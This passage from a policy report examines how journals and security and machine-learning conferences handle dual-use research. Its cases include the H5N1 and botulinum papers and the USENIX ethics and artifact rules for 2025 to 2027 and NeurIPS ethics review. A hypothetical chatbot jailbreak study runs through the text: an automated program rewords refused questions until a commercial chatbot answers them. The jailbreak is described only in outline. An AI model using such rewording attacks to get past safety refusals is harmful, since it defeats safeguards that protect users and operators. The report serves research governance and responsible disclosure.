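The lack of a system for restricted access probably influenced the result. By March the choice seemed to be full publication or none, which GBH described as a big reason for the board's reversal. Changes to the manuscripts and the evidence also contributed. Nobody can say how many of the twelve would have preferred restricted access if officials had offered it. The whole board, including the dissenters, still wanted the government to create such a system for future papers.

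Michael Osterholm, who had voted for Kawaoka's paper and against Fouchier's, accused officials of planning the meeting to get the result they wanted. CIDRAP's *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* quotes his letter to the NIH, in which he called the evidence presented "very 'one-sided'". He thought officials cared more about escaping a dilemma than about weighing risks. Osterholm directed CIDRAP, a research centre at the University of Minnesota, but it also covered the official response. In CIDRAP's *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012), the NIH's Amy Patterson replied that he had misunderstood some points and had not commented on the draft agenda when he had the chance. The meeting was closed, so outsiders have little basis for judging who was right.

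### Publication in full

*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May. Fouchier had to wait longer because the Dutch government kept its export controls after the Americans dropped their objections. He withheld his revised manuscript from *Science* because an American journal that had received it would have had a constitutional right to print it. He eventually applied for an export licence while disputing that he needed one, and *Science* published the paper in June.

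*Nature* printed a risk assessment with Kawaoka's paper. The assessor thought a highly competent laboratory could exploit the information immediately, but that the paper did not contain enough to produce a fully dangerous pathogen. The editors also announced that they might still reject later papers on security advice, but for the foreseeable future would neither redact key results nor let a third party distribute the full text to selected readers. Government Executive's *One of two nearly censored bird flu papers published* (2012) quotes their explanation that a paper without key results or methods "disables subsequent research and peer review". The editors also could not imagine a sensible test for choosing the readers and did not believe that university laboratories would keep the information confidential for long.

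This policy keeps the methods section complete, but when a valuable warning contains one dangerous detail, editors must either print the detail or suppress the warning. The editors of *Science* preferred an international access system, which would have spared them that choice.

In November 2012 the biosecurity board's draft report listed four features that might justify restricting an H5N1 paper: the research creates a risk of substantial harm, the harm could come soon, countermeasures are missing or inadequate, and others could misuse the work with little further information and readily available skills. The board suggested that authors might delay publishing a finding until countermeasures were ready. Less than a year later, scientists in California took a similar approach with a finding about botulinum toxin.

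### The missing sequence of "type H"

Botulinum toxin comes from a bacterium and is the most poisonous substance known. Scientists had identified seven types, A to G, the last of them in 1970, and antitoxins existed for all seven. In October 2013 Stephen Arnon and colleagues at the California Department of Public Health reported an eighth, which they called type H. They had found it in bacteria from a baby with botulism. The bacteria produced type B toxin and a second toxin that the available antitoxins did not neutralise in their tests.

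The *Journal of Infectious Diseases* published the discovery in two papers that left out the botulinum toxin's gene sequence. The authors feared that someone might use the sequence to make the toxin before an antitoxin was ready. The journal waived its rule that authors deposit such sequences in a public database. Casadevall, Enquist and colleagues wrote in *Redaction of sensitive data in the publication of dual use* (2013) that they knew of no earlier case in which a life-science journal had redacted a paper for security reasons.

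The authors themselves proposed the omission after consulting several federal agencies. David Hooper, the journal's deputy editor, told CIDRAP (*Scientists find new botulinum toxin, withhold genetic details*) that the editors had debated it at length and that the sequence "wouldn't be withheld forever". The plan was to release it once an antitoxin was available. The agencies did not order the omission. Korch (2014), who wrote *Clarification Regarding Novel Clostridium botulinum Toxin* from the government's side, denied that there had been any recommendation to withhold the sequence or any condition on publication.

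David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who had advised the editors, called the researchers' conduct "responsible and prudent" in GBH's *Why Scientists Held Back Details On A Unique Botulinum Toxin* (2014). He said there would be no defence if someone misused the new toxin. An editorial by Casadevall, Relman and four colleagues also praised the journal, but it was hardly independent, since all six had signed the biosecurity board's 2012 defence of redacting the influenza papers.

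The argument for withholding the toxin's gene sequence was still good on the evidence available in 2013. Doctors learned that a patient might not respond to standard treatment, and they could act on that warning without the sequence. Withholding it unnecessarily would slow some research until it was released, but publishing it, as with the car-key algorithm, could not be undone.

### What other laboratories could not check

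Scientists use a new toxin's gene sequence to compare it with known toxins. Without the sequence, readers could not check how closely type H resembled the other seven types and had to rely on the authors' antitoxin tests. Another laboratory could repeat those tests only if it had the bacterium.

Here the botulinum researchers had an advantage over the influenza journals, because American rules on dangerous pathogens already provided a way to vet laboratories and send them the strain. But the rules did not ensure that anyone would send it quickly. GBH's *Who's Protecting Whom From Deadly Toxin* (2014) covered the resulting dispute, and Pandora Report's *C. botulinium's Deadliest Toxin* summarised NPR's finding that Arnon had been reluctant to share the new toxin with other scientists or federal officials.

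Researchers from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the University of Wisconsin eventually tested the strain. In June 2015 they reported that existing type A antitoxin blocked the supposedly untreatable toxin in mice and in nerve cells. A licensed product containing antitoxins to all seven known types also worked. The toxin's gene sequence was a hybrid, with some regions resembling a known type A toxin and others a known type F toxin. The team classified the toxin as a variant of type A.

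Susan Maslanka, the first author, told CIDRAP she guessed that the results conflicted because the California group had used an older antitoxin, developed for the US military, which may have been weaker. Her team also wanted further studies with purified toxin before settling its name and fully describing its risks. The toxin was still dangerous, but the strongest reason for secrecy, the lack of any treatment, no longer applied.

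Scientists at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had already published the sequence in December 2014. The FDA had consulted the CDC and knew that existing antitoxins had neutralised the toxin in early tests. No published study had yet shown this, so an outside reader could reasonably have thought that the FDA was releasing dangerous information. Officials had revised their view of the risk about six months before the public saw the evidence.

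The missing sequence was only partly to blame for the slow correction. The decisive test required the strain, so reluctance to distribute the bacterium may have mattered more. But the sequence would have shown other specialists that the toxin resembled type A, giving them an obvious reason to try type A antitoxin again. The journal made matters worse by planning to withhold the sequence until an antitoxin was available, because the secrecy hindered the research that could show whether one already was. If the 2015 results are right, a suitable antitoxin existed when the papers came out.

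In a commentary on the new results, Paul Keim, a former chair of the biosecurity board and another signatory of the 2013 editorial, still approved of the authors' caution and of the journal's decision to print the warning without the sequence. However, he thought the authors could have sent the strain to other laboratories sooner, perhaps even before publication, and could have shared the sequence confidentially under the contracts laboratories use to exchange biological material. Instead, other scientists had to determine the sequence again. The California department replied that it rarely dealt with discoveries of this kind. It said it had seen no immediate threat, had chosen to proceed carefully, and had handed control of the strain to the federal government.

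Keim suggested two safeguards. A third party with no stake in the research could manage access to withheld data, or the authors could accept a deadline for releasing it. The access scheme for AI-designed proteins later used the first idea. A deadline would have given everyone a reason to retest the toxin quickly, but it might have passed before any antitoxin was ready. An independent custodian seems better for the botulinum case because rival laboratories could have examined the evidence without making the sequence public or letting the authors decide who could check their claim.

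## Security conferences: ethics committees and the USENIX rules of 2025 to 2027

The journals that handled the influenza and botulinum papers had to improvise because they rarely received such papers. Security conferences receive attack papers every year and have written general rules for them. The four leading conferences, which together published 1,154 papers in 2024, are the USENIX Security Symposium, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (IEEE S&P), the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security (CCS) and the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS). They developed their ethics rules in response to disputes about how researchers had carried out experiments, and later extended the rules to cover what a paper should reveal.

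### The Menlo Report

In 2009, computer network researchers were arguing about botnets, groups of infected computers that criminals control remotely. Researchers can study a botnet by infiltrating it, but the owners of the infected machines never agreed to take part in research. *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, a paper by Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues for the November 2026 edition of CCS, traces the field's first proposals for ethical standards to this dispute. The debate led to the Menlo Report, a set of principles for research on computers and networks, published in 2012.

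The Menlo Report adapts an older guide for medical research and has four principles. Respect for persons covers informed consent and the protection of vulnerable people. Beneficence covers the balance of risks and benefits, and justice covers fairness. The fourth is respect for law and the public interest. Beneficence matters most when researchers decide whether to publish an attack, because the flawed system's users are at risk and researchers cannot ask millions of them for consent.

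Conferences took up these ideas slowly. USENIX Security put one sentence about ethics into its 2013 call for papers. NDSS followed in 2015, and IEEE S&P and CCS in 2017. In 2022, IEEE S&P became the first of the four to mention the Menlo Report, the field's usual ethical reference. Some of the researchers whom Hantke and colleagues interviewed found the report not very "actionable" and too closely tied to the problems of its time. According to *Ethics in Computer Security Research* (Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez and colleagues, 2025), the US Department of Homeland Security has since marked the report as archived without replacing it.

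### Hypocrite Commits

Outsiders can propose changes to the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used open-source operating system, and the kernel's developers check them. To test whether someone could slip vulnerabilities into such a project, researchers at the University of Minnesota deliberately submitted flawed changes without asking the developers first. IEEE S&P accepted their paper, known as "Hypocrite Commits", for its 2021 conference, but the authors withdrew it after the developers objected and a public controversy followed.

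During peer review, reviewers advised the researchers to consult their institutional review board, the university committee that approves research on human subjects. The board decided that the study was not human-subjects research, although the experiment depended on how real developers would respond. Sri Ramulu and colleagues conclude that a review board's decision may not be enough to determine whether a security study is ethical. USENIX now tells authors the same thing, because it does not expect these boards to know security research well.

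Nine of the 20 people Hantke and colleagues interviewed mentioned Hypocrite Commits when explaining why conferences began to take ethics more seriously. One senior researcher thought the paper was only "a catalyst" and that attitudes across society had been changing anyway.

This well-known case is of limited use as a guide to publication because the developers objected to the experiment, which withdrawing the paper could not undo. If the researchers had described the same weakness without testing it on real developers, the main question would have been whether the description helped attackers. Interviewees in the Hantke study distinguished between harm caused by doing research and harm caused by publishing it.

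Conference ethics committees are better placed to prevent harm from publishing a study than harm from conducting it. Several interviewees complained that the committees see a study only after the researchers have finished it. This is a serious failing when the experiment itself caused harm. With an attack paper, the committee can still ask the researchers to warn a vendor or remove a detail, provided they have not already posted a preprint.

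### Research ethics committees

IEEE S&P and USENIX Security set up research ethics committees in 2022, and NDSS now has one too. The first USENIX committee was a semi-formal group of 15 experienced reviewers whom the chairs asked to look at difficult cases. In the 2000s, a programme committee could meet in one room and discuss every submission, including its ethics, but submissions to the big conferences have more than doubled since 2020 alone.

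As at NeurIPS, these committees only advise. One or two members read each flagged paper and question its authors through the submission website, and the programme chairs make the final decision.

As a compromise, chairs sometimes publish a paper with a public statement about its ethics on the first page. A networking conference did this in 2015 for Encore, a study of web censorship that critics thought might endanger users in repressive countries. NDSS did it in 2021 for a paper on tracking people through the small website icons that browsers store. When Hantke and colleagues asked former chairs about the practice, some valued the openness about how the committee had reached its decision, while others thought it taught authors that good results excuse bad conduct. One senior researcher pointed out that the copy on a preprint server usually lacks the statement. For attack papers, a more basic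 objection is that the statement doesn't withhold any information from attackers.

The committees also depend on reviewers to notice problems. A reviewer who concentrates on the technical work may never flag a risky paper, so one interviewee suggested checking a random sample of submissions. Several junior researchers wanted to consult a committee before starting a project. Senior members thought this would take too much time, and an earlier advice service had closed after few people used it. One reason may be that the researchers who most need advice do not realise it.

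Conferences can also reach different decisions about the same paper. One interviewee had seen one of the four leading conferences reject a paper on ethical grounds and another accept it. Two others were not worried about rejected papers being published at lesser venues, where one of them said they have "basically no impact". That may be true for the authors' careers, but attackers have no reason to care about a venue's prestige.

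### How authors write about ethics

Hantke and colleagues studied how practice had changed by analysing 99 calls for papers, the oldest from 1998, and 37 review forms. They interviewed ten senior researchers, most of them former chairs, and ten junior ones. They also searched the papers that the four conferences published between 2000 and 2024 for phrases such as "ethical considerations" and "review board". These phrases were largely absent until the late 2000s, but by 2024 they appeared in 22.3 per cent of papers, ranging from 16.5 per cent at CCS to 28.3 per cent at USENIX Security.

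A single phrase was enough for a paper to count, so the share with a real discussion of ethics was probably lower. Growth in research on human users, where ethics sections have long been normal, may also explain part of the rise. The interviews show which opinions exist but not how common they are, and people who care about ethics were more likely to agree to take part. One of the four authors, Ben Stock, was also a vice co-chair of USENIX Security 2025, which introduced the most disputed rules, although the paper covers criticism of those rules at length.

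Sri Ramulu and colleagues manually reviewed all 1,154 papers from 2024, recording whether each one mentioned ethics, had a separate ethics section or reported disclosing a vulnerability. They also interviewed 24 researchers. Authors were inconsistent in what they reported, concentrating on review-board approval, the protection of human subjects and responsible disclosure, and seldom weighing harms against benefits.

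This omission matters a great deal in an attack paper. Authors who write only that they told the vendor haven't explained why the public should have the details if the vendor cannot fix the flaw. They may well have thought about it, since published ethics sections leave out much of what research teams discuss. USENIX tried to get more of this reasoning into published papers.

### 2025: compulsory ethics sections

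USENIX's *Announcement and Call for Papers* (2024) required every submission to the August 2025 conference to discuss ethics and argue that both the research and its publication were ethical. Authors got an extra page for this discussion and for explaining how they would share their artifacts. The committee could reject a paper that failed to address possible harms, whatever its scientific value. Authors also had to declare on the submission website that they believed their plans for after publication were ethical.

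Under the accompanying guidelines, USENIX expected researchers to tell those responsible for a flaw as soon as they found it, because somebody else might discover it in the meantime. Authors who had told nobody by the time they submitted had to show convincingly that the delay was in users' interests, or the committee could reject the paper. Where a flaw affected many organisations, USENIX suggested going through a coordinating body such as CISA, the American cybersecurity agency. This advice would have helped in the Megamos Crypto case, where the warning went to only one company in a long supply chain.

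USENIX also told authors to share their artifacts or give a detailed justification for withholding them. Authors had to provide the material only after acceptance, so the reviewers who accepted an attack paper might never have seen its code. According to USENIX's *Submission instructions*, the artifact committee then checked that everything the authors had promised was permanently available to the public. Authors who broke a promise risked a ban from later rounds.

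The call for the first round had a revision date of 22 August 2024, and papers were due on 4 September. Its opening list of changes mentioned only an "extra page to discuss" ethics, and the word "must" appeared later in the document. The online version was clearer, listing a "mandatory discussion". Many authors were surprised by the requirement. Hantke and colleagues report a rejection rate of over 20 per cent in that round, mainly because of missing ethics sections.

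*An Analysis of the Peer Review Process in Security* (Doupé, 2025) quotes the programme chairs as saying that they administratively rejected 350 of the year's 2,385 submissions (14.7 per cent) for breaking the submission policies, 245 in the first round and 105 in the second. Those policies also covered formatting and anonymity, so the figure is not a count of ethics rejections.

The two figures are consistent if both count administrative rejections. The 245 papers would then be more than 20 per cent of the first round, and the 105 papers about 9 per cent of the second at most. Authors quickly learned to include the section, though that does not mean they thought harder about ethics.

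### 2026: artifacts at submission

For the 2026 conference, USENIX asked authors to provide their artifacts with the paper so reviewers could use them when deciding whether to accept it. It allowed exceptions for licensing restrictions, for possible harm to people in the study, and for attacks that someone could use before defences were in place. Authors had to explain any omission in an appendix called "Open Science".

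The exception for attacks works well when the vendor is preparing a patch, because authors can withhold their code until the patch is ready and then have no further reason for secrecy. The exception is harder to apply to a jailbreak that the vendor can only partly block, because nobody can say when the defences will be good enough.

In its call for artifacts, USENIX said that an exception applied only if reviewers accepted the authors' justification. If reviewers disagreed, the authors had to share the material or lose their acceptance. The exception covered only the sensitive items, so someone who withheld an exploit still had to publish the harmless measurements and scripts or risk rejection. In its *Ethics and open science policy*, USENIX threatened to reject papers immediately for failure to share artifacts, even after conditional acceptance.

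For the sensitive items, USENIX recommended public archives, such as Zenodo, that store files permanently and let authors approve requests to see them. This is half of what Paul Keim suggested after the botulinum affair, because an independent body keeps the file but the authors still choose who can check their work.

The 2026 rules left a gap in peer review. Authors with a good enough reason could withhold an artifact from both the public and the programme committee. They could later show it in confidence to the artifact committee, which accepted exploits under embargo and could award badges for material that would never become public. But by then the programme committee had already accepted the paper, perhaps without seeing the evidence that most needed checking.

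USENIX also made the ethics section more formal. It had to be an appendix called "Ethical Considerations", and USENIX could reject a paper without review if the appendix had the wrong title. Authors had to list everyone the work might affect, including companies and the research team itself, and describe the possible harms to each, what they had done to reduce them and what harm remained. They then had to justify doing the research and, separately, publishing it. This separation was an improvement for attack papers, because publishing the results of a harmless laboratory experiment can still be dangerous.

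The guidelines required researchers who tested a live service, such as a commercial chatbot, to consider the costs to its owner and the effects on other customers. They also had to look after colleagues who might read disturbing material, such as the output of a successful jailbreak, and to report whom they had told about a vulnerability and what happened as a result.

USENIX came to accept more secrecy about breaches of a company's terms of service. In 2025 it told authors to justify any such breach in the paper. In 2026 it still expected them to have weighed the risks, but acknowledged that they might want to leave out some or all of the details. Leaving them out spares researchers from publishing an admission that a company's lawyers could use, but makes it harder for readers to judge whether an ordinary customer could have carried out the attack.

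### 2027: an optional ethics appendix and private artifacts

In its preliminary rules for 2027, USENIX reverses the most unpopular change by no longer requiring an ethics appendix, although it strongly encourages one. It expects papers that use established methods to need little ethical analysis, and wants authors and reviewers to focus on new or substantial risks. Reviewers will still assess the ethics of every paper, and the committee can reject a paper on ethical grounds. Authors who write too little about ethics may have to answer questions during the review.

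The Open Science appendix remains compulsory, but the rules for withheld artifacts have changed. USENIX now accepts that some material must stay private because of "adversarial risk", but asks authors to show it to reviewers if at all possible. Authors mark in the appendix which items will not be released to the public. If a contract or law prevents them from sharing something even with reviewers, they have to explain this.

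This is the most important change of the three years for restricted attack research. Under the earlier rules, authors with a good reason to withhold an artifact from the public could also withhold it from reviewers. Now they can keep a dangerous file from the public and still let reviewers check it. The arrangement relies on reviewers not to leak what they receive.

The 2027 call is weaker on disclosure because it omits the rule about telling those responsible for a flawed product before submission, and it recommends the 2026 guidelines only as a resource. The committee could still reject a paper whose authors had warned nobody, but the current call no longer includes a warning about this. USENIX could easily restore the rule in the final version, which would help authors and the users of flawed products.

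### One paper under the 2027 rules

In the earlier chatbot study, the researchers' program got a commercial chatbot to answer 140 of 200 questions it should refuse. Suppose the researchers are willing to publish the program, the settings and the scores, but not the 140 reworded questions that worked.

They should first tell the company, even though the 2027 call doesn't spell this out. They submit the paper by 25 August 2026. Its Open Science appendix lists the program, settings and scores as public material and the rewordings as material for reviewers only, with web links to all of it. They have until 28 August to remove identifying details and upload the files, but they cannot change the paper during these three days. After that they cannot change the files either, which stops them from quietly replacing a list after finding mistakes in it.

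The links must not reveal who the authors are or track who opens them. The ban on tracking protects the reviewers' anonymity, but it also means the authors cannot tell whether an outsider has found the list. The files must stay online until 15 December.

The assigned reviewers can now read the rewordings and recount the successes, but readers of the published paper will not be able to. If the committee rejects the paper early, on 6 October, the reviewers will have had the list for more than five weeks, and the authors cannot resubmit in the second round. If the paper passes this stage, the authors answer the reviewers' questions between 5 and 12 November. A reviewer might ask whether the company has blocked the rewordings, or why the search program is safe to publish when the rewordings are not. The second question is hard to answer because anyone with the program could produce a new list.

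The committee decides on 3 December. It may accept the paper outright or require some changes by 15 December. Acceptance requires the authors to publish every submitted artifact that can be public. USENIX has not said in the call who decides whether the rewordings can be public. In 2026 the reviewers decided, and the same arrangement would make sense here.

The final paper is due on 14 January 2027 and must include a permanent link to the public material, which the artifact committee checks. The rewordings could go in a restricted archive, where other researchers could at least request them.

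If the company is still working on a repair, the authors have until 11 February to request an embargo, which delays the paper until 11 August 2027. This gives the company almost a year from submission. That is generous for a hosted chatbot, but no carmaker could have repaired the Megamos Crypto flaw in that time. The embargo ends on the same date for every paper, however long the repair takes.

An embargo is useful only in the first round, because USENIX publishes all second-round papers on 11 August. Authors who care most about the company's repair could therefore wait for the second round and submit by 26 January. The public would see the paper on the same day as with an embargo, and reviewers would get the list five months later. However, another team might publish first.

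Embargoes are also hard to reconcile with the artifact rules. In 2026 USENIX still required authors whose paper was embargoed to submit their material for the public availability check, and asked them to warn the artifact committee chairs. It did not explain how code could be public while the paper was secret. If the search program went online in January, a capable attacker would have little need to wait for the paper in August.

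### CCS, IEEE S&P, NDSS and WOOT

CCS leaves ethical questions to its track chairs, who each oversee papers in one area of security, and has no central ethics committee. The chairs may understand a dangerous detail better than a general committee would, but two of them could easily treat similar papers differently. For 2026, CCS asked the community to comment on a draft of its call for papers, which does not strictly require review-board approval but asks authors to reason about ethics beyond what such a board demands.

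The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy prints a summary of up to 500 words with every accepted paper, giving the committee's reasons for accepting it and any remaining concerns. The authors can add a reply of the same length. For restricted research, the committee could use the summary to tell readers that it had not seen an artifact or had been unable to check a number. However, the summary omits concerns that the authors have already dealt with, so readers may not learn that the committee objected to a missing file and later received it in private.

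NDSS is closer to USENIX because it has an ethics committee and refers authors to the Menlo Report. Of the four conferences, only USENIX so far requires an ethics section in every paper.

WOOT is a smaller USENIX conference devoted entirely to attacks. In the *WOOT '26 Call for Papers*, USENIX asks authors to explain, where relevant, why the benefits of their research outweigh the harms. They must also describe the steps they have taken or plan to take about any vulnerabilities. Because planned steps count, they can submit before telling the vendor, but USENIX warns them against long disclosure periods. Authors should plan to publish their artifacts, though the chairs can make exceptions case by case. They can also ask for their paper to stay offline until the event. WOOT welcomes work already presented at hacker conferences such as Black Hat. Keeping these papers secret during review achieves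 little because the work is already public, but reviewers can still test the claims and improve the explanation.

### Do compulsory ethics sections help?

Critics say the 2025 rules produced compliance rather than thought. One former chair told Hantke and colleagues that "almost anyone I've talked to hates it", mainly because of the rejections over form. Another senior researcher compared the rules to strict password policies, which made people less secure by leading them to reuse passwords. There was already some evidence for this view, as two junior researchers mentioned copying phrases from other papers or having a language model write the section.

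Others questioned whether the benefit justified the effort. Few submissions had raised serious ethical concerns, and six interviewees thought that some research, such as cryptographic theory or the analysis of code on a researcher's own computer, did not need a long ethics discussion. The rules also changed from year to year, so authors had to rewrite the ethics section whenever they moved a paper to another conference.

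Supporters reply that an optional section misses the authors who most need it. According to one interviewee, the papers with the worst ethical problems are those whose authors "don't realize that ethics is applicable". More than half of the interviewees said that writing the section helped them reflect, and one now uses their USENIX section as a starting point for other papers. The burden is also small, because a few sentences are enough for harmless work. USENIX argued that ethics plays a part in every submission because the conference is about applications.

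Hantke and colleagues side with the supporters and recommend a section in every paper, with clearly defined exceptions. Authors would explain who is affected, how, what they have done to reduce harm, and why they went ahead. If these answers showed that the work was harmless, they would not need to write more. This is a sensible compromise because it makes all authors consider the possible harm, and a good paper would not be rejected over the title of an appendix.

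The dispute matters less for attack papers than it seems, because people who have just broken a commercial product usually know that publication carries a risk. Their papers tend to lack an argument for releasing each sensitive part, and a general requirement to discuss ethics does not reliably produce one. A reviewer who asks a specific question, such as why the search program should be public, is more likely to get a useful answer. The 2027 rules allow such questions, but busy reviewers have to think of them.

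Ethics sections in USENIX papers were optional in 2024 and compulsory in 2025 and 2026, and will be optional again in 2027. Comparing how often attack papers from these years explain the decision to publish may soon provide better evidence. If the explanations disappear in 2027, the compulsory sections did not create a lasting habit.

### What reviewers want besides a working attack

Reviewers care strongly about whether an attack is new. Doupé reports on interviews with 21 programme-committee members, 12 of whom had been chairs. Nineteen named novelty as a criterion, nine named correctness, seven named the evaluation and six named the writing. One chair said that security has no established measures of quality and that novelty is subjective. The sample is small, and the members who did not name correctness surely care about it too.

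Even so, the answers suggest that withholding data may not hurt a paper's chances very much. Reviewers can usually tell from the general method whether an attack is new. They need the inputs and outputs to check whether it worked as often as claimed, but a committee mainly interested in novelty may not ask for them. USENIX has added scientific rigour to its criteria for 2027, which might encourage reviewers to ask for this data.

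An attack paper must also add to what readers know about security. USENIX wants WOOT papers to expose poorly understood mechanisms, present new attacks or show the limits of existing attacks and defences. It excludes machine-learning papers that only solve an old problem again with a new tool. At USENIX Security, a paper on a model's robustness must involve an adversary who deliberately tries to affect the system, so a study of robustness to random noise is out of scope.

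These expectations affect which parts of a paper authors can withhold. A list of 140 prompts that worked on one chatbot last summer is weak grounds for acceptance, so authors lose little by keeping it private. Explaining why the chatbot's safeguards failed, and showing that other chatbots fail in the same way, is a much stronger contribution. That explanation may be more useful to a skilled attacker than the list, but without it reviewers would have little reason to accept the paper.

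## Machine-learning venues: ethics review at NeurIPS, ICML and TMLR

Security conferences wrote their rules for researchers who attack systems. NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, three of the largest machine-learning conferences, mostly publish papers about building, training and testing models. Their ethics rules deal mainly with discrimination, surveillance, treatment of human subjects and misuse of personal data. Researchers who submit a jailbreak paper to them have to work out for themselves how these rules apply to a deliberate attack.

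### From the impact statement to a code of ethics

In 2020 NeurIPS introduced ethics review and began requiring authors to include a "broader impact" statement on the possible good and bad effects of their work on society. Researchers disagreed about whether the conference should have these rules and how to apply them.

A year later, NeurIPS (2021) built on the statement with a checklist that also covered other parts of responsible research. After surveying authors, the organisers wanted to bring these questions closer to the writing of the paper. NeurIPS adopted a Code of Ethics in April 2023, according to its *2024 Ethics Reviewers Guidelines* (2024). Authors no longer need a separate section on broader impacts, but they must still complete the checklist.

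NeurIPS has softened its advice on attacks since 2022. NeurIPS (2022) told authors who had found a possible harm that they "should also discuss any mitigation strategies", and gave "providing defenses in addition to attacks" as one example. The 2026 checklist keeps the example, but NeurIPS now tells authors that they "could" discuss such strategies. The checklist therefore gives less support to a reviewer who wants an attack paper to include a defence.

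### Safeguards, disclosure and reproducibility

Three instructions in the NeurIPS Code of Ethics matter most for restricted attack research. Authors should release models with a high risk of misuse only with safeguards, such as a code of conduct that users must accept before getting access. Authors who expose a security vulnerability should follow "the responsible disclosure procedures of the system owners". Every submission should include enough information for others to reproduce its results, which can mean code, data and model weights.

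The instruction on safeguards does not suit attack papers well because it covers only models. In the earlier chatbot study, one language model reworded the questions that the chatbot refused. If the researchers had trained that model for the purpose, its weights would probably need safeguards. If they had instead prompted a commercial model, they would have only a program to release. That program could be just as useful to an attacker, but the Code does not mention safeguards for programs.

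The Code gives the system's owner a great deal of power over disclosure. It instructs authors to follow the owner's procedure but, like the English judge in the Volkswagen case, sets no deadline. It also gives no guidance for cases where the owner has no procedure or never replies, or where the same jailbreak works on five companies' chatbots and their procedures conflict.

The instructions on reproducibility and disclosure can conflict. A company might ask the chatbot researchers to keep their method secret until it has a fix, while NeurIPS expects them to explain the method well enough for others to repeat the study. The Code does not rank the two duties. Often the researchers can satisfy both by publishing the search program's design and settings but withholding the 140 successful rewordings. NeurIPS (2026) makes this easier in its handbook by accepting "descriptions of the code" as one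 way to support reproduction.

This compromise fails when the attack is a single simple trick. Anyone who understands the trick can use it, so the authors cannot make the result reproducible without also giving the public the attack. They can only delay the paper, but the handbook's rules on publishing accepted papers include no embargo like USENIX's.

The NeurIPS Code also prohibits the circulation of research that "builds upon or facilitates illegal activity". This rule would cause more trouble if the organisers took it literally, because many attack papers could help someone commit a crime. But the conference plainly expects to receive such papers, since it advises authors to consider adding defences to them. The rule appears under human rights and was probably written for other work. A short note exempting security research would remove the doubt.

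NeurIPS can investigate a paper after the conference, revoke its status as a publication and inform the authors' employers. But the Code gives so little guidance on how to handle a disclosure that it would be hard to punish someone fairly for mishandling one.

### What authors can answer on the checklist

The paper template from NeurIPS (2026) includes a checklist of 16 questions. Authors answer "yes", "no" or "N/A" to each and add a justification of one or two sentences. If a paper has no checklist, the organisers reject it before review. Reviewers take the answers into account, and the conference publishes them with the final paper.

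Answering "no" is generally not a reason for rejection. The chatbot researchers could answer "no" to the question on open access to data and code, and explain that the rewordings still work on a widely used product. NeurIPS tells reviewers not to reject a paper just for lacking code, unless the code is central to the contribution.

Authors have less freedom on the question about reproducibility. NeurIPS warns that reviewers will view a "no" unfavorably, whether or not the code is released. A paper that introduces a new algorithm should make clear how to reproduce it. If only registered users can access a model, other researchers should still have some way to reproduce or verify the results. Authors who withhold a dangerous file could reasonably apply the same principle and offer it to vetted researchers. If they offered it to nobody, they would need to show that readers could check the main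 claim without it.

Another question covers safeguards for releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse, such as language models, image generators and datasets taken from the internet. A collection of working jailbreaks is also data, so authors could use their answer to describe who may see it and on what conditions.

The NeurIPS checklist has 16 questions, and none is about whether the authors told the owner of a vulnerable system. The closest is whether the research follows the Code of Ethics, which authors can answer with "yes" and one vague sentence. Authors who never contacted the owner could therefore complete the checklist without revealing it. NeurIPS could fix this by asking authors who report attacks whom they told, when, and what happened next, as USENIX did in its 2026 guidelines.

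The rules are stricter in the conference's separate track for datasets and evaluations. NeurIPS (2026) expects reviewers to have access to a new dataset from the day of submission, without asking the lead researcher personally. In rare cases, authors may restrict access for ethical reasons, but only through an established and efficient system for checking applicants. *ADVERSA* offered its prompts to researchers on request, and would need a more formal arrangement to publish them as a dataset in this track. If the main contribution is a reusable program, such as a toolkit for testing chatbots, the authors must normally release the code when they submit.

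### Who flags a paper and who reviews it

Reviewers and area chairs (senior researchers who each oversee a group of submissions) can flag a NeurIPS paper for ethics review. The review form has a box for major concerns about "safety and security", which reviewers should use when they need an expert's help. If the problem is already clear to them, they tell the area chair directly.

NeurIPS's examples of clear problems include a paper that fails to discuss how someone could misuse its method. In such cases, reviewers and area chairs decide whether the authors should add the discussion or submit the paper elsewhere, so an attack paper with an obvious omission may never reach an ethics reviewer. This saves time, but it leaves some of the judgement to people who may know little about security.

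The ethics reviewers are volunteers who sign up through a form. In 2026 NeurIPS asked each of them to review up to five papers, mostly between 6 and 20 July. In its 2024 guidelines, NeurIPS asked them to consider whether the flagged concern was valid, whether the technical reviewers had missed another, and whether the authors had done enough to reduce the risk. A paper did not have to remove the risk completely. This standard is sensible for jailbreak papers, because requiring a complete defence would keep most of them unpublished.

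Authors see the ethics reviews without the reviewers' names and can reply. In 2026 they received their reviews on 22 July, had until 27 July for a first response, and could continue the discussion until 3 August. They could not submit a revised paper during this time. Emergency ethics reviews continued until 13 August, so some could arrive too late for authors to answer.

Ethics reviewers only advise, but in extreme cases the programme chairs can reject a paper on ethical grounds, whatever its scientific quality. NeurIPS does not publicly label flagged papers, and if a paper is accepted, its authors choose whether to publish the ethics reviews. This protects researchers from suspicion when a flag was mistaken, but readers of a published attack may never learn that an ethics reviewer wanted the authors to remove part of it.

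The ordinary reviews of accepted papers become public, together with the authors' replies. If a reviewer asked the chatbot researchers for an example of a successful rewording, they would have to answer carefully. They could put the rewordings in the supplementary file instead, since reviewers must keep submitted code and data confidential, but reviewers don't have to open that file.

### How often ethics review changes the outcome

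Ethics review has rarely led NeurIPS to reject a paper. In 2021, the chairs accepted a small number of papers conditionally and rejected one on ethical grounds, according to the conference's retrospective. Reviewers flagged 474 papers (4.37 per cent of submissions) for ethics review in 2022 and 502 (3.77 per cent) in 2023 (NeurIPS, 2023).

Many of these flags were mistakes. Of the 419 papers flagged in the main track in 2022, 115 had no category of concern, so somebody had to read them to find the problem. NeurIPS found no apparent ethical issue in 103 of the 115, about a quarter of all main-track flags. The organisers also used keywords such as "surveillance" and "facial recognition" to search for papers that reviewers should have flagged but had not. These examples suggest that they worried more about missing a privacy problem than a dangerous attack.

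At ICLR 2023, the five programme chairs went through 190 flagged papers themselves and sent the difficult cases to an ethics committee, according to ICLR's blog. The only account for 2025 is second-hand. CSPaper's *ICLR 2025 Townhall* (2025), a community forum post, lists "attack methods without mitigation" among reviewers' concerns. It gives no number for attacks, but the largest group of concerns, with 38 flagged papers, was about whether authors had used data legally.

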